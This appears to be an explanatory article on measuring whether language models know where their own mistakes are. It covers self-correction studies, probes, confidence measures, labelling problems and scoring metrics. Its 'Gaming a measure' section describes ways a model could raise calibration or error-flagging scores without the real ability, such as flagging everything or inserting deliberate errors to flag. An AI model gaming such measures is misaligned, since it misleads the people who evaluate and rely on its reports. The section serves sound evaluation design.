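# Measuring whether a language model knows where its own mistakes are

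## What it means for a model to know where its mistakes are

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Its factual answers, solutions to mathematics problems and computer code are often right in most places and wrong in a few. People who rely on these answers would like to know which parts are wrong, and since the model wrote them, an obvious approach is to get that information from the model. Researchers ask the model to mark its doubtful statements, examine the probability it assigned to its own words, or train small programs to detect errors from its internal calculations. Each method yields a score, but it is harder to establish whether a good score means that the model can tell the right parts of its answer from the wrong ones.

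Suppose a model writes a biography that makes 20 claims, and only claims 4, 11 and 17 are wrong. Someone asks the model to flag every claim that is or may be wrong, and it flags claims 4, 9, 11 and 12. A reader who trusted the flags would find two of the mistakes, waste time on two correct claims, and never check claim 17. Someone also gives each claim a suspicion score and sorts the claims from most to least suspicious. The three wrong claims rank first, fourth and tenth.

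### Detecting, locating and correcting

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides a model's ability to catch its mistakes into three abilities. Detecting means judging that an answer contains an error somewhere. Locating means identifying where the error is, which Li takes to be the first wrong step of a solution. Correcting means producing a right answer. A model that adds "some of this may be inaccurate" to the biography has detected an error. To locate the errors, it must pick out claims 4, 11 and 17, and to correct them, it must replace those claims with true statements. *MEDEC* (2024), a benchmark of medical errors in clinical notes, scores the same three tasks separately.

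It would be natural to expect each ability to need the one before it, but the evidence doesn't bear that out.

Models can often tell that a long text contains a mistake without being able to locate it. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues gave six large models, of the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, records of runs by AI agents, which are models that carry out a task by themselves, one action after another. The runs had 20 to 200 steps, and human annotators had marked the first mistake in each failed run. The best of the six models identified that step correctly in 26.8 percent of software-engineering runs and 32.3 percent of computer-use runs. Judging only whether a run had failed was easier, though every model was biased toward either failing good runs or passing bad ones. Size alone didn't help with locating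 mistakes. A model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which Rahman and colleagues trained on such annotations, did better than the large ones. On short texts, the difference between detecting and locating can be small. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports that on MEDEC's notes, models such as Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o reached an accuracy of 0.70 at saying whether there was an error and 0.66 at identifying the sentence that contained it.

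A model may also point to the sentence that contains an error without being able to tell whether that sentence is wrong. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) used pairs of clinical notes that differ in one sentence, which is wrong in one note and right in the other. Fifteen models of 3 to 70 billion parameters read the notes one at a time and gave a verdict on each, with evidence. Thirteen of them did worse than random guessing at getting both notes of a pair right. Models often called both notes wrong, and in most of those pairs the evidence they quoted from the faulty note was the faulty sentence. This may not mean they had located the error. The errors in such notes concern things like diagnosis and treatment, so a model could quote the sentence that names the diagnosis without having noticed anything wrong with it.

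A model can correct a mistake without detecting it, because a request to check its work prompts it to solve the problem again, and the second attempt is sometimes right. Li gave three older models 500 grade-school word problems and went back over the ones each model got wrong. Claude 3 Haiku had 148 wrong solutions. It recognised 15 of them as wrong when Li asked whether each was correct, but reached the right answer on 43 when Li asked it to check and fix them. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions and fixed only 45. Li asked for verdicts on wrong solutions only, so GPT-3.5's high detection rate could come from a readiness to call anything wrong.

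A model that can solve a problem can't necessarily find the mistake in someone else's solution. Llama 3.1-405B solves 96.8 percent of GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math problems. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave it wrong student solutions to problems from that set, and it identified the first wrong step in 49.9 percent of them. Including the correct solution raised this to only 62.4 percent, partly because a student may solve the problem differently from the reference solution, so the steps don't line up.

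Knowing where a mistake is can help a model correct it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) had the model PaLM 2 write step-by-step solutions to simple puzzles. In one, it had to put the words *hypochlorite*, *ponderosa*, *phone* and *credulity* in alphabetical order. It made its first mistake in the fourth step, where it left out *hypochlorite*, but it restored the word in the last step and got the right answer. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly about where such mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none 52.9 percent of the time. But when the researchers cut off PaLM 2's wrong solutions just before the first mistake and had it write a new continuation, it corrected 44 percent of its wrong answers on a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, compared with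 20 percent when they cut at a random step.

The location has to be right, though. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 3 to 120 billion parameters on their own wrong solutions and found that restarting from before the first error succeeded 2.7 times as often as restarting with the error left in. In Li's experiment, hints based on the model's own guess at the location lowered the repair rate for GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku but raised it for DeepSeek-Chat, where the sample was only 30 errors.

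Much of this evidence concerns models reading students' solutions, doctors' notes, or other agents' runs, rather than text they wrote themselves. A model that misses someone else's mistake might still have some internal trace of its own mistakes, though that trace may not appear in its output.

### Where to look for the knowledge

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. After "She was born in", for instance, the model might give "Vienna" a probability of 0.6 and "Graz" 0.2, and spread the remainder thinly over everything else. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that it actually wrote gives the probability of the whole text:

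p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ the next and so on, and the upright bar means "given".

The model computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token in each. People can't interpret these lists by looking at them, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and predicts something from them, in this case error. The usual probe multiplies each number in a list by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the probe's weights using examples in which the researcher already knows what is right and what is wrong, and leaves the language model unchanged.

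Evidence that a model knows where its mistakes are can come from three places: what it writes (flags, or a statement such as "80 percent sure"), the probabilities it assigned to its own words, and its internal states.

The three signals can disagree. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) compared them on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The study took arithmetic problems with several linked steps, replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one, and looked for signs that the model registered the change. A probe scored above 0.98 at telling the altered problems from the clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No signal from the token probabilities scored above 0.70. The stated confidence clustered at two extreme values, and answers were wrong about as often at one extreme as at the other. Yet the same probe did hardly better than chance at predicting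 whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong. A probe can therefore show that information about an error is present without showing that it affects what the model does next. Because the errors were planted, the study also leaves open how well the probe would detect mistakes the model made itself.

Here, "know" means only that something in the model's words, probabilities or hidden states correlates with where it is wrong. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) records the sceptical view that models have no real cognition, and that their apparent self-knowledge is a by-product of copying patterns in the training data. Someone who holds that view can still find the flags on claims 4 and 11 useful.

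### From whole answers to parts

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, published in July 2022 by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, set the terms for much of this research. The researchers had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer a question, then showed the model its own answer and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability the model gave to "(A)" P(True). One reason not to simply use the probability of the answer's own tokens is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. For example, the model has to divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

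With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) mostly stayed near 50 percent and gave little information. With some examples it became fairly well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities roughly matched how often the answers were right. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50 percent were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They called this predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model gave a P(IK) of 18 percent, which rose to 78 percent when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. The ability generalized unevenly to other tasks. After training on trivia questions, P(IK) scored 0.86 at separating trivia questions the model could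 answer from those it couldn't, where 0.5 is chance, but 0.61 on a story-completion test.

Both measures give one number per question or answer. For the biography, that would be a single probability for all 20 claims together. A low probability would be justified, but it would not show which claims were wrong. Later work used smaller units. For *FActScore* (2023), people broke model-written biographies into single facts and checked each against Wikipedia, for about $4 per biography. The systems tested got between 42.5 and 71.5 percent of their facts right, but the study did not ask the models about their errors. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has models attach a confidence to every claim in a long answer, and *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) compares models' confidence in individual words of a translation with the spans that human annotators marked as wrong.

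### Gaming a measure

Gaming a measure means raising the score without having the ability that the score is supposed to reflect. It takes three forms.

The crudest is a degenerate policy, a fixed response that ignores the content. A model that flags all 20 claims of the biography catches every mistake in it, and some common metrics give this policy a high score. One is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged parts that are really wrong) with recall (the share of wrong parts that were flagged). Zhang and Beheshti point out that on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong notes, a model that always answers "error" gets an F1 of two thirds without telling the right note from the wrong one in any pair. In their results, the models with the highest F1 were typically the worst at telling pairs apart. In the puzzle data of Tyen and colleagues, 85 percent of the answers are wrong,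 and Tyen (2024) explains in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* that calling every solution incorrect gets a weighted F1 of 78 out of 100. GPT-4, when asked once per solution for the location of any mistake, scored lower than that on three of the five tasks.

A model can also make its flags more accurate by changing what it writes. If it adds three absurd claims to the biography, such as that its subject was born on the Moon, and flags exactly those, the flags are perfect but the biography is worse. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) faced this danger in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, where they trained a model to give a confidence with each answer. They penalised the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An honest confidence of 50 percent on an answer with an even chance of being right receives a penalty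 of 0.25 each time. A nonsense answer with a confidence of 0 receives no penalty, so training on the penalty alone would favour nonsense.

Their remedy was to add a reward of 1 for a right answer. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports p, the expected total is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². An answer with an even chance of being right now scores 0.25 on average, and nonsense scores 0. But the remedy depends on the choice of penalty. With the logarithmic penalty, which is also standard, the expected penalty for honestly reporting 50 percent is about 0.69. The even-chance answer then scores 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, which is again lower than the score for nonsense.

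A model can also score well by relying on a correlate, a feature that tends to go with error, and this is the hardest case to rule out. If exact dates in biographies are wrong more often than nationalities, a model that flags every date will score well, but so would a reader who had never seen the model before. Kadavath and colleagues raised the concern that their own P(IK) scores might capture how hard a question is in general rather than what the particular model knew. They compared two models of equal size with different training data, on trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Where only model A was right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. Where only B was right, A's was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model gave higher average P(IK) to the questions it could answer, a small but real difference of about six percentage points. The underlying question is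 whether models have privileged access to their errors, meaning information that an equally capable outside reader of the same text would lack.

A model can game a score without the model or anyone else intending it, because training that rewards a score favours whatever raises it. A misleadingly good score can also arise without that training. On a set of programming tasks, Kadavath and colleagues found that their smallest models had low average squared gaps between P(True) and the outcome, which would usually be a good result. Nearly every program those models wrote was wrong, so assigning a low P(True) to all of them was enough to keep the gaps small.

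## Deciding where a mistake really is

Every score for locating errors compares the model's answer with a label that marks where the mistakes are. For example, someone has to decide that claims 4, 11 and 17 in a biography are wrong before a model can be credited with finding two of the three mistakes. The label comes from a person, another model or a checking program. If it puts a mistake in the wrong place, a model that locates the mistake correctly loses points, and there is often more than one defensible place to put it.

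### Mistakes without an obvious place

Suppose the biography contains the phrase "born in 2002", and the year is wrong. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses this phrase to show how a label can cover more than the mistake. A labeller marks the whole phrase, though perhaps only the last token, "02", is wrong. Where the mistake starts depends on the correct year. It starts at "02" if the correct year is 2010, but at "20" if it is 1987.

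Some false statements can't be traced to a single wrong word. "Galileo was Kepler's teacher" names two real astronomers who wrote to each other. Replacing Galileo with Michael Maestlin makes the sentence true, but so does replacing Kepler with Benedetto Castelli, or "teacher" with "correspondent". Obeso and colleagues call such errors relational. They asked a language model to mark single items such as names and dates, but when the items were real and the connection between them was doubtful, it tended to mark a longer phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946".

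An omission has no location in the text. If the biography leaves out its subject's conviction for fraud, its 20 claims may all be true, and flagging any of them would not identify the omission. In mathematics, a labeller can mark the step that needed the missing piece. For example, if a solution divides both sides by x without ruling out x = 0, the error is at the division. In *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of mathematical solutions, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had annotators count a missing condition or justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity.

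One problem in ProcessBench asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A model's solution subtracts 360 and correctly gets cos 208°. It then applies a false rule, that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ), and gets cos(−28°). The next step uses the fact that an angle and its negative have the same cosine to get cos 28°. The correct answer is 152, so the solution is now heading toward a wrong answer, but the first error is in the step that applied the false rule. The last step reasons correctly from that step's wrong result.

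### First errors and inherited errors

Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of steps after the first error debatable, and they ask only for the earliest wrong step. Researchers who label every step need a rule for the later ones, and their rules differ. In *BioPRM* (2026), a study of laboratory protocols, an early error does not automatically make later steps wrong. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as wrong if it relies on the earlier mistake, and as correct if it ignores or retracts it. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a collection of mathematical proofs for training error detectors, labels every step after the first error as incorrect, whether or not it depends on that error.

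Which steps count as mistakes can determine a model's score. For example, a ten-step solution might have its first error in step 4. Steps 5, 6, 8 and 10 use the wrong result, while steps 7 and 9 do not. One model flags only step 4, and another flags every step from 4 on.

| Rule for later steps | Steps labelled wrong | Recall of the model that flags only step 4 | Precision of the model that flags steps 4 to 10 |
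|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong only if wrong in themselves | 4 | 100% | 14% |
| Wrong if they rely on the error | 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 20% | 71% |
| All wrong after the first error | 4 to 10 | 14% | 100% |

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues faced this problem when testing models on PRMBench, another benchmark. They had instructed models to mark all steps after the first error as wrong, but PRMBench's default score treats only the erroneous steps themselves as wrong. That score would have penalised any model that followed the instruction, so the researchers scored only the location of the first error.

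Labelling every step after the first error as wrong also makes position a useful clue, since the wrong steps are then always at the end. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, calculated AUROC with such labels for four models that stated a confidence after each step. Ranking the steps by position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.74, well above the models' stated confidence. Theron therefore also compared steps only with others at the same position, which removes the advantage of knowing the position.

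### How the unit changes the score

Researchers locate errors by token, by span (a run of neighbouring tokens, such as a name or a date), by claim, by line of code or by reasoning step. Claims suit relational errors because a claim can be false as a whole. But someone has to extract claims from the text first, and Obeso and colleagues chose spans partly because rewritten claims don't line up with the original tokens. Steps suit arguments, but Zheng and colleagues found that models split some solutions into fragments and wrote others as a few long paragraphs, so they had a model divide them all again into steps of similar size. Lines of code have clear boundaries, but a programmer can often fix the same bug by changing different lines.

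The biography from earlier shows how much the choice of unit matters. Its wrong claims are 4, 11 and 17, and the model flagged 4, 9, 11 and 12. Suppose claims 4 and 11 are 5 tokens long, claims 9 and 12 are 10, and claim 17 is 30. Suppose also that the biography has five paragraphs of four claims each, and that a paragraph counts as wrong if it contains a wrong claim and as flagged if it contains a flagged one.

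| Unit | Wrong | Flagged | Wrong and flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 40 | 30 | 10 | 33% | 25% |
| Claim | 3 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| Paragraph | 3 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 67% |

The model's output is the same in every row. Its flags all look correct when scored by paragraph, because the two false alarms fall in a paragraph that also contains a real mistake. Its recall is poor when scored by token, because the mistake it missed is long.

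A span's score also depends on how one combines the scores of its tokens. Obeso and colleagues use the highest. If the tokens of "born in 2002" have suspicion scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.9, the span gets 0.9. The average would be 0.275, too low to flag the span at a threshold of 0.5. Using the highest score makes sense when one token carries the mistake, but it makes false alarms more likely on long spans. If each correct token had an independent 5 percent chance of a high score, a correct span of 5 tokens, the median length in one of their test sets, would raise a false alarm 23 percent of the time. At 13 tokens, a length that about a tenth of the spans reach, the figure would be 49 percent.

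The unit also affects how easily a model can give a usable answer. When Samanta and colleagues asked models for the number of the first wrong step, 0.8 percent of attempts failed to produce a usable location. When the models had to quote the faulty text word for word, 26.9 percent of attempts failed, because a quotation that did not match the text counted as a failure. Studies of "self-localization" may therefore differ partly because of how accurately models copy text.

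Judging larger units can also exclude the hard cases. Obeso and colleagues found that models judged whole sentences they had written more accurately than single spans. But the sentence test included only sentences whose marked items were all correct or all incorrect. This excluded mixed sentences, such as those with a correct name and a wrong date, where locating the mistake matters most.

### How good the labels are

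ProcessBench has some of the most careful labels available. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open-weight models to problems ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level. Each solution went to three annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise, who had a reference solution and looked for the earliest wrong step. If they disagreed, up to two more annotators joined until three gave the same answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions that never reached such agreement, about 30 percent of the total.

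Even among the solutions kept in ProcessBench, annotators disagreed far more often on faulty solutions, where they had to locate the error, than on correct ones. The first three annotators were unanimous on 80 to 96 percent of correct solutions, depending on the problem set, but on only 48 to 67 percent of faulty ones. Discarding the disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also means that a ProcessBench score measures performance on the clearer cases.

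Checking the final answer would take much less effort, but it can't replace this work. In the hardest problem set, 51.8 percent of solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step.

ProcessBench scores a model by its accuracy on faulty solutions, where it must name the exact step, and its accuracy on correct solutions, where it must report no error. Its F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which differs from the F1 that combines precision and recall:

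F1 = 2 · A(faulty) · A(correct) / (A(faulty) + A(correct))

A model that never reports an error scores 0, however many correct solutions it passes. In 2024 Zheng and colleagues measured 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini, an early reasoning model. In October 2026 Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured 84.7 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 79.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer models are probably not worse than o1-mini at finding mathematical errors. The two studies used different prompts, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues count some true but poorly justified steps as errors where ProcessBench does not. When scores are this high, disagreement about what counts as a mistake may explain much of the gap to a perfect score.

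Few researchers can pay for so many expert readings, and most now use models as labellers. Theron used a single judge, Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the problem, a reference solution and the steps to be graded. The prompt specified that valid reasoning from an earlier wrong result is not an error. On 200 solutions from the two easier parts of ProcessBench, the judge identified the exact first wrong step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions, came within one step in 94, and found no error in 97 of the 100 error-free ones. Coming within one step is a generous standard for short solutions, since a random guess does so 44 percent of the time when there are six steps. Theron also located the errors in 30 of the experiment's own solutions without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with the judge on 28. All 30 had wrong final answers, so this check doesn't measure how often the judge reports errors in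 correct solutions.

Samanta and colleagues used a panel of three models, Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. All three chose the same first wrong step in 68 percent of cases, and they were within one step of each other in 79 percent. When no two agreed, the researchers took the median, so if the models chose steps 2, 5 and 9, the label was step 5, even though only one model had chosen it. The models also come from one developer and may share blind spots, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Samanta and colleagues say that the panel's verdict is not ground truth, and they use it to compare methods.

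Agreeing on which tokens are wrong is even harder. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) has models quote the faulty fragments of a solution, and counts every token that overlaps a fragment as wrong. The test labels average the annotations of two strong models, GPT-5 and o3. Although each model supplied half of the label, its own annotations get an F1 of only 79 to 88 against that average on faulty solutions.

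A mechanical checker doesn't reliably locate mistakes either. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a model write each step of a proof twice, once in ordinary language and once in the language of Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. If the Lean version failed, they labelled the ordinary one wrong. Claude Opus 5 then read a sample without seeing the labels. It disputed 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Often the mathematics was sound and only the Lean version was faulty. The researchers removed the types of failure where this happened most, but Claude still considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound in each of the two largest remaining types.

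To label factual mistakes, Obeso and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet web search and had it pick out the entities in a text (names, dates, places, numbers, citations) and check each one. An entity counted as wrong if Claude found it to be false or could not verify it. A person checked 50 of the entities and agreed with 84 percent of the labels. Because the sample was small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 92 percent. The check also did not measure how many mistakes Claude overlooked.

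To test the labeller, the researchers had a model rephrase passages from Wikipedia and insert 904 factual errors into 100 texts, and they recorded where each error was. The labeller caught 729 of the errors, a recall of 80.6 percent. It also marked 15.8 percent of the unchanged entities as wrong.

### What imperfect labels do to a perfect detector

Suppose a set of biographies contains 1,000 entities, of which 100 are wrong, and a perfect detector flags exactly those 100. At the rates just given, the labeller marks as wrong about 81 of the 100 wrong entities and 15.8 percent of the 900 correct ones, or about 142. It therefore marks about 223 entities as wrong.

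The detector's 100 flags match 81 of these labels, so its measured precision is 81 percent. It flagged 81 of the 223 entities labelled wrong, so its measured recall is only 36 percent. If w is the share of entities that are really wrong, s the labeller's recall and f its false positive rate, a perfect detector gets:

measured precision = s

measured recall = s · w / (s · w + f · (1 − w))

The recall is low because wrong entities are rare and most of the labeller's marks are false alarms. If 30 percent of the entities were wrong, the measured recall would be 69 percent, and if 50 percent were wrong, it would be 84 percent. A detector that copied all of the labeller's verdicts would score 100 percent on both measures, even though only 36 percent of its flags would be right in the first example.

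The calculation assumes that one entity in ten is wrong and that the labeller does as well on ordinary model output as on the altered Wikipedia texts, though Obeso and colleagues think those texts were probably easier to check. The calculation also treats errors the labeller misses as correct entities. In Obeso and colleagues' audit, every missed error was an entity the labeller had not picked out, and their tests score only entities it did pick out. If the calculation left out the missed errors too, the perfect detector's precision would rise to 100 percent, but its recall would stay at 36 percent.

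Its AUROC would then be about 0.68. Obeso and colleagues' best probes score about 0.90 on long texts with labels of this kind. Well over one in ten entities in those texts may be wrong, or the labeller may raise fewer false alarms there. But the probes were also trained on the same labeller's verdicts. If the labeller tends to flag obscure names as wrong, for instance, a probe can raise its score by flagging them too.

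### Natural and injected errors

Experimenters who inject an error know exactly where it is, which is how Obeso and colleagues could measure what their labeller missed. They can also compare two texts that differ only in the error, as in Zhang and Beheshti's paired clinical notes. And they can place the error at random, so that a detector gains little from recognising difficult material, where natural errors are concentrated.

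The disadvantage of injected errors is that the model didn't make them. A model often writes a wrong date because it doesn't know the right one, so it has little to check the date against. An injected date may replace one that the model knows. High scores on injected errors can therefore overstate how well a model would find its own.

An inserted mistake can also stand out for reasons unrelated to truth. Suppose an experimenter writes "Oslo" after "She was born in", where the model would most likely have written "Vienna". The model gives "Oslo" a very low probability, and that probability would be just as low if Oslo were the right answer. A method based on token probabilities may therefore detect the editing rather than the error. To tell the two apart, an experiment also needs insertions that are unexpected but true.

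Natural errors avoid both problems, but their labels are uncertain. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not show Lean's verdicts to the model that wrote their proofs, because a model that saw them would have repaired its mistakes or given up. Theron analysed only problems that a model solved in some attempts and failed in others. Lack of ability alone can't explain a mistake on such a problem, so these mistakes are a fairer test of whether the model notices when it goes wrong.

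A model that finds injected errors but misses its own may proofread well but have little knowledge of where it goes wrong. A model that finds its own errors but misses randomly inserted ones may be recognising hard passages, or it may have a signal that exists only for text it generated. Telling these last two explanations apart requires comparing the model with an outside reader of the same text.

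## Asking the model to mark its own errors

The most direct way to test whether a model can identify the errors in its answer is to ask it to find them. An evaluator can ask for a list of doubtful claims, the number of the first wrong step, or a quotation of the faulty words.

### Scoring the flags

The model's flags on the biography from earlier divide its 20 claims into four groups:

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims |
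|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2 (claims 4 and 11) | 2 (claims 9 and 12) |
| Not flagged | 1 (claim 17) | 15 |

As before, precision is 50 percent (2 of the 4 flagged claims are wrong) and recall is 67 percent (the model flagged 2 of the 3 wrong claims). The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that the model flagged, which is 2 of 17, or 12 percent. Many studies instead report specificity, the share of correct claims that the model did not flag, which is 15 of 17, or 88 percent.

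F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

For the biography it is 57 percent. When precision and recall are far apart, F1 lies closer to the lower one.

Precision depends on the share of claims that are wrong. If 10 of the 20 claims were wrong and the model had the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would rise from 50 to 85 percent, though it would be no better at telling wrong claims from correct ones. Precision figures from tests with different error rates are therefore hard to compare.

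When the model flags errors by quoting them, the usual score is the overlap between the quoted words and the labelled ones. Min and colleagues calculate it by token. Suppose the label covers the two tokens of "2002" and the model quotes all four tokens of "born in 2002". Recall is 100 percent and precision is 50 percent. Scoring by exact match would give this flag no credit, while counting any overlap as a match would give it full credit.

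For step-by-step solutions, the common score is exact first-error accuracy, the share of faulty solutions in which the model correctly identifies the first wrong step. It gives no partial credit for picking a nearby step.

### Finding a mistake and repairing it

Early work on self-correction mostly treated it as a single process, in which a model reviewed its answer and revised it. On reasoning problems, this often turned right answers into wrong ones. In November 2023, Tyen and colleagues separated finding the mistake from repairing it, to see which was failing. They collected 2,186 solutions that PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, including sorting words, closing brackets and multi-step arithmetic.

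GPT-4 had the best score in the study, 52.9 percent, but it was looking for PaLM 2's mistakes rather than its own. PaLM 2 found its own mistakes in at most 24.7 percent of solutions, averaged over the puzzles. The researchers expected this figure to be biased because they had selected the solutions by whether PaLM 2's final answer was right.

The method of asking also affected the results. Tyen and colleagues asked for one verdict on the whole solution, a yes or no on each step, or written reasoning about each step before the verdict. Accuracy on solutions without a mistake fell considerably from the first method to the third. They suggest that each additional piece of output gives the model another chance to raise a false alarm. Written reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 68 to 10 percent on logical deduction, but raised it from 65 to 91 percent on the puzzle about shuffled objects.

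PaLM 2 was much better at fixing mistakes. When it restarted just before the true first mistake, it corrected 18 to 44 percent of its wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Restarting the same solutions at a random step corrected 5 to 22 percent.

Repair can also turn a right answer wrong, because some right answers contain a mistake from which the model later recovered, and a restart may lose the recovery. On the shuffled-objects puzzle, 6.7 percent of the right answers became wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculate that at these rates a model that was right half the time would improve to 68.6 percent, while one that was right 99 percent of the time would fall to 92.8 percent. They also simulated locators of varying accuracy and found that for most puzzles the gains exceeded the losses once the locator was right about 60 to 70 percent of the time. A small model they trained to find mistakes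 beat the much larger PaLM 2 on four of the five puzzles, but didn't reach that accuracy.

### Restarting where the model says it went wrong

Samanta and colleagues tested whether models could locate their own mistakes. They used eight open-weight models from three families: Llama 3 (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). The problems came from six benchmarks covering competition mathematics, word problems, common sense and graduate-level science.

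As prompted, each model wrote its solution with one observation, calculation or deduction per paragraph, and the software paused it at each paragraph break. If the final answer was wrong, the model received a numbered list of its steps and had to identify the first wrong one. The software deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there. It could go through this loop up to ten times.

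In one case, Qwen 2.5-32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines. Its mistake was in step 3, where it chose a method that used an arbitrary perpendicular direction. It first named step 4 as the first error, so restarting from there kept the wrong method and led to another wrong answer. The second time, it named step 3, and the new continuation used the correct formula and reached the correct answer, 7.

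A restart is clean if the remaining text contains no error, meaning the model named the first wrong step or an earlier one. The panel of three Claude models described earlier provided the reference location of the first error. Depending on the model, 36 to 90 percent of restarts were clean. When the researchers joined the same solutions into unstructured text and asked the models to quote the error, the range was 17 to 67 percent.

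Much of this difference comes from the unusable quotations, which didn't match the text. On solutions where both methods gave a usable location, models with at least 14 billion parameters placed the error too late 25 percent of the time with numbered steps and 30 percent without them. Smaller models showed no clear improvement. Numbering the steps therefore made it much easier for models to state where an error was, but only slightly improved their ability to find it.

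The 2.7-fold advantage of clean restarts may overstate the benefit of a correct location, because the clean and unclean restarts came from different solutions. A model may be better at both locating and repairing mistakes on easier problems. Tyen and colleagues restarted the same solutions at true and random locations, so their comparison is better evidence that the location itself matters.

Accuracy rose by 15 to 31 percentage points when a checker that knew the right answer ended the loop once the model reached it. Some of that gain would come from repeated attempts alone, especially on multiple-choice questions, where a model can eventually guess the right option. The version with unstructured text gained less overall, but it had fewer real chances to try again, because a quotation that didn't match the text used up one of its ten attempts.

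### Without a checker

In ordinary use nobody tells the model that its answer is wrong, so Samanta and colleagues also had the models judge their own answers before looking for an error. Here recall is the share of wrong answers that a model judged wrong, and specificity is the share of right answers that it accepted. The table gives the results of the first check. Its last column is recall minus the false positive rate (the share of right answers that the model rejected). A model that rejects answers at random scores 0, however often it rejects them.

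| Model | Recall | Specificity | Recall minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 77% | 43% | 20 points |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 59% | 77% | 36 points |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 42% | 91% | 33 points |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 15% | 95% | 10 points |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 21% | 97% | 18 points |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 43% | 95% | 38 points |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 85% | 89% | 74 points |
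| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 88% | 92% | 80 points |

The smallest Llama has higher recall than the largest, but mainly because it rejects more answers, both correct and incorrect. The smaller Qwen models accept almost every answer. Only the two GPT-OSS models combine high recall with high specificity.

Across all models, the first check had a recall of 55 percent and a specificity of 89 percent. When the checks from every round of the loop are counted, recall was 75.7 percent and specificity was 74.9 percent. Recall rose over the rounds while specificity fell sharply. Selection can explain at least part of this fall, because a right answer leaves the loop once the model accepts it. The right answers still in the loop after the first round therefore include those the model has already rejected by mistake.

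One remedy had the model write questions about the facts and calculations in its solution, then answer them without seeing the solution. This raised recall on the first check from 55 to 59 percent without lowering specificity. The effect was largest for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose recall rose from 21 to 52 percent, though its specificity fell from 97 to 90 percent.

With the ordinary self-check, the whole procedure corrected 10.8 percent of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9 percent of the initially right ones wrong. If these rates held at every level of accuracy, the procedure would raise the accuracy of a model that was initially right less than about 73 percent of the time and lower the accuracy of a better one.

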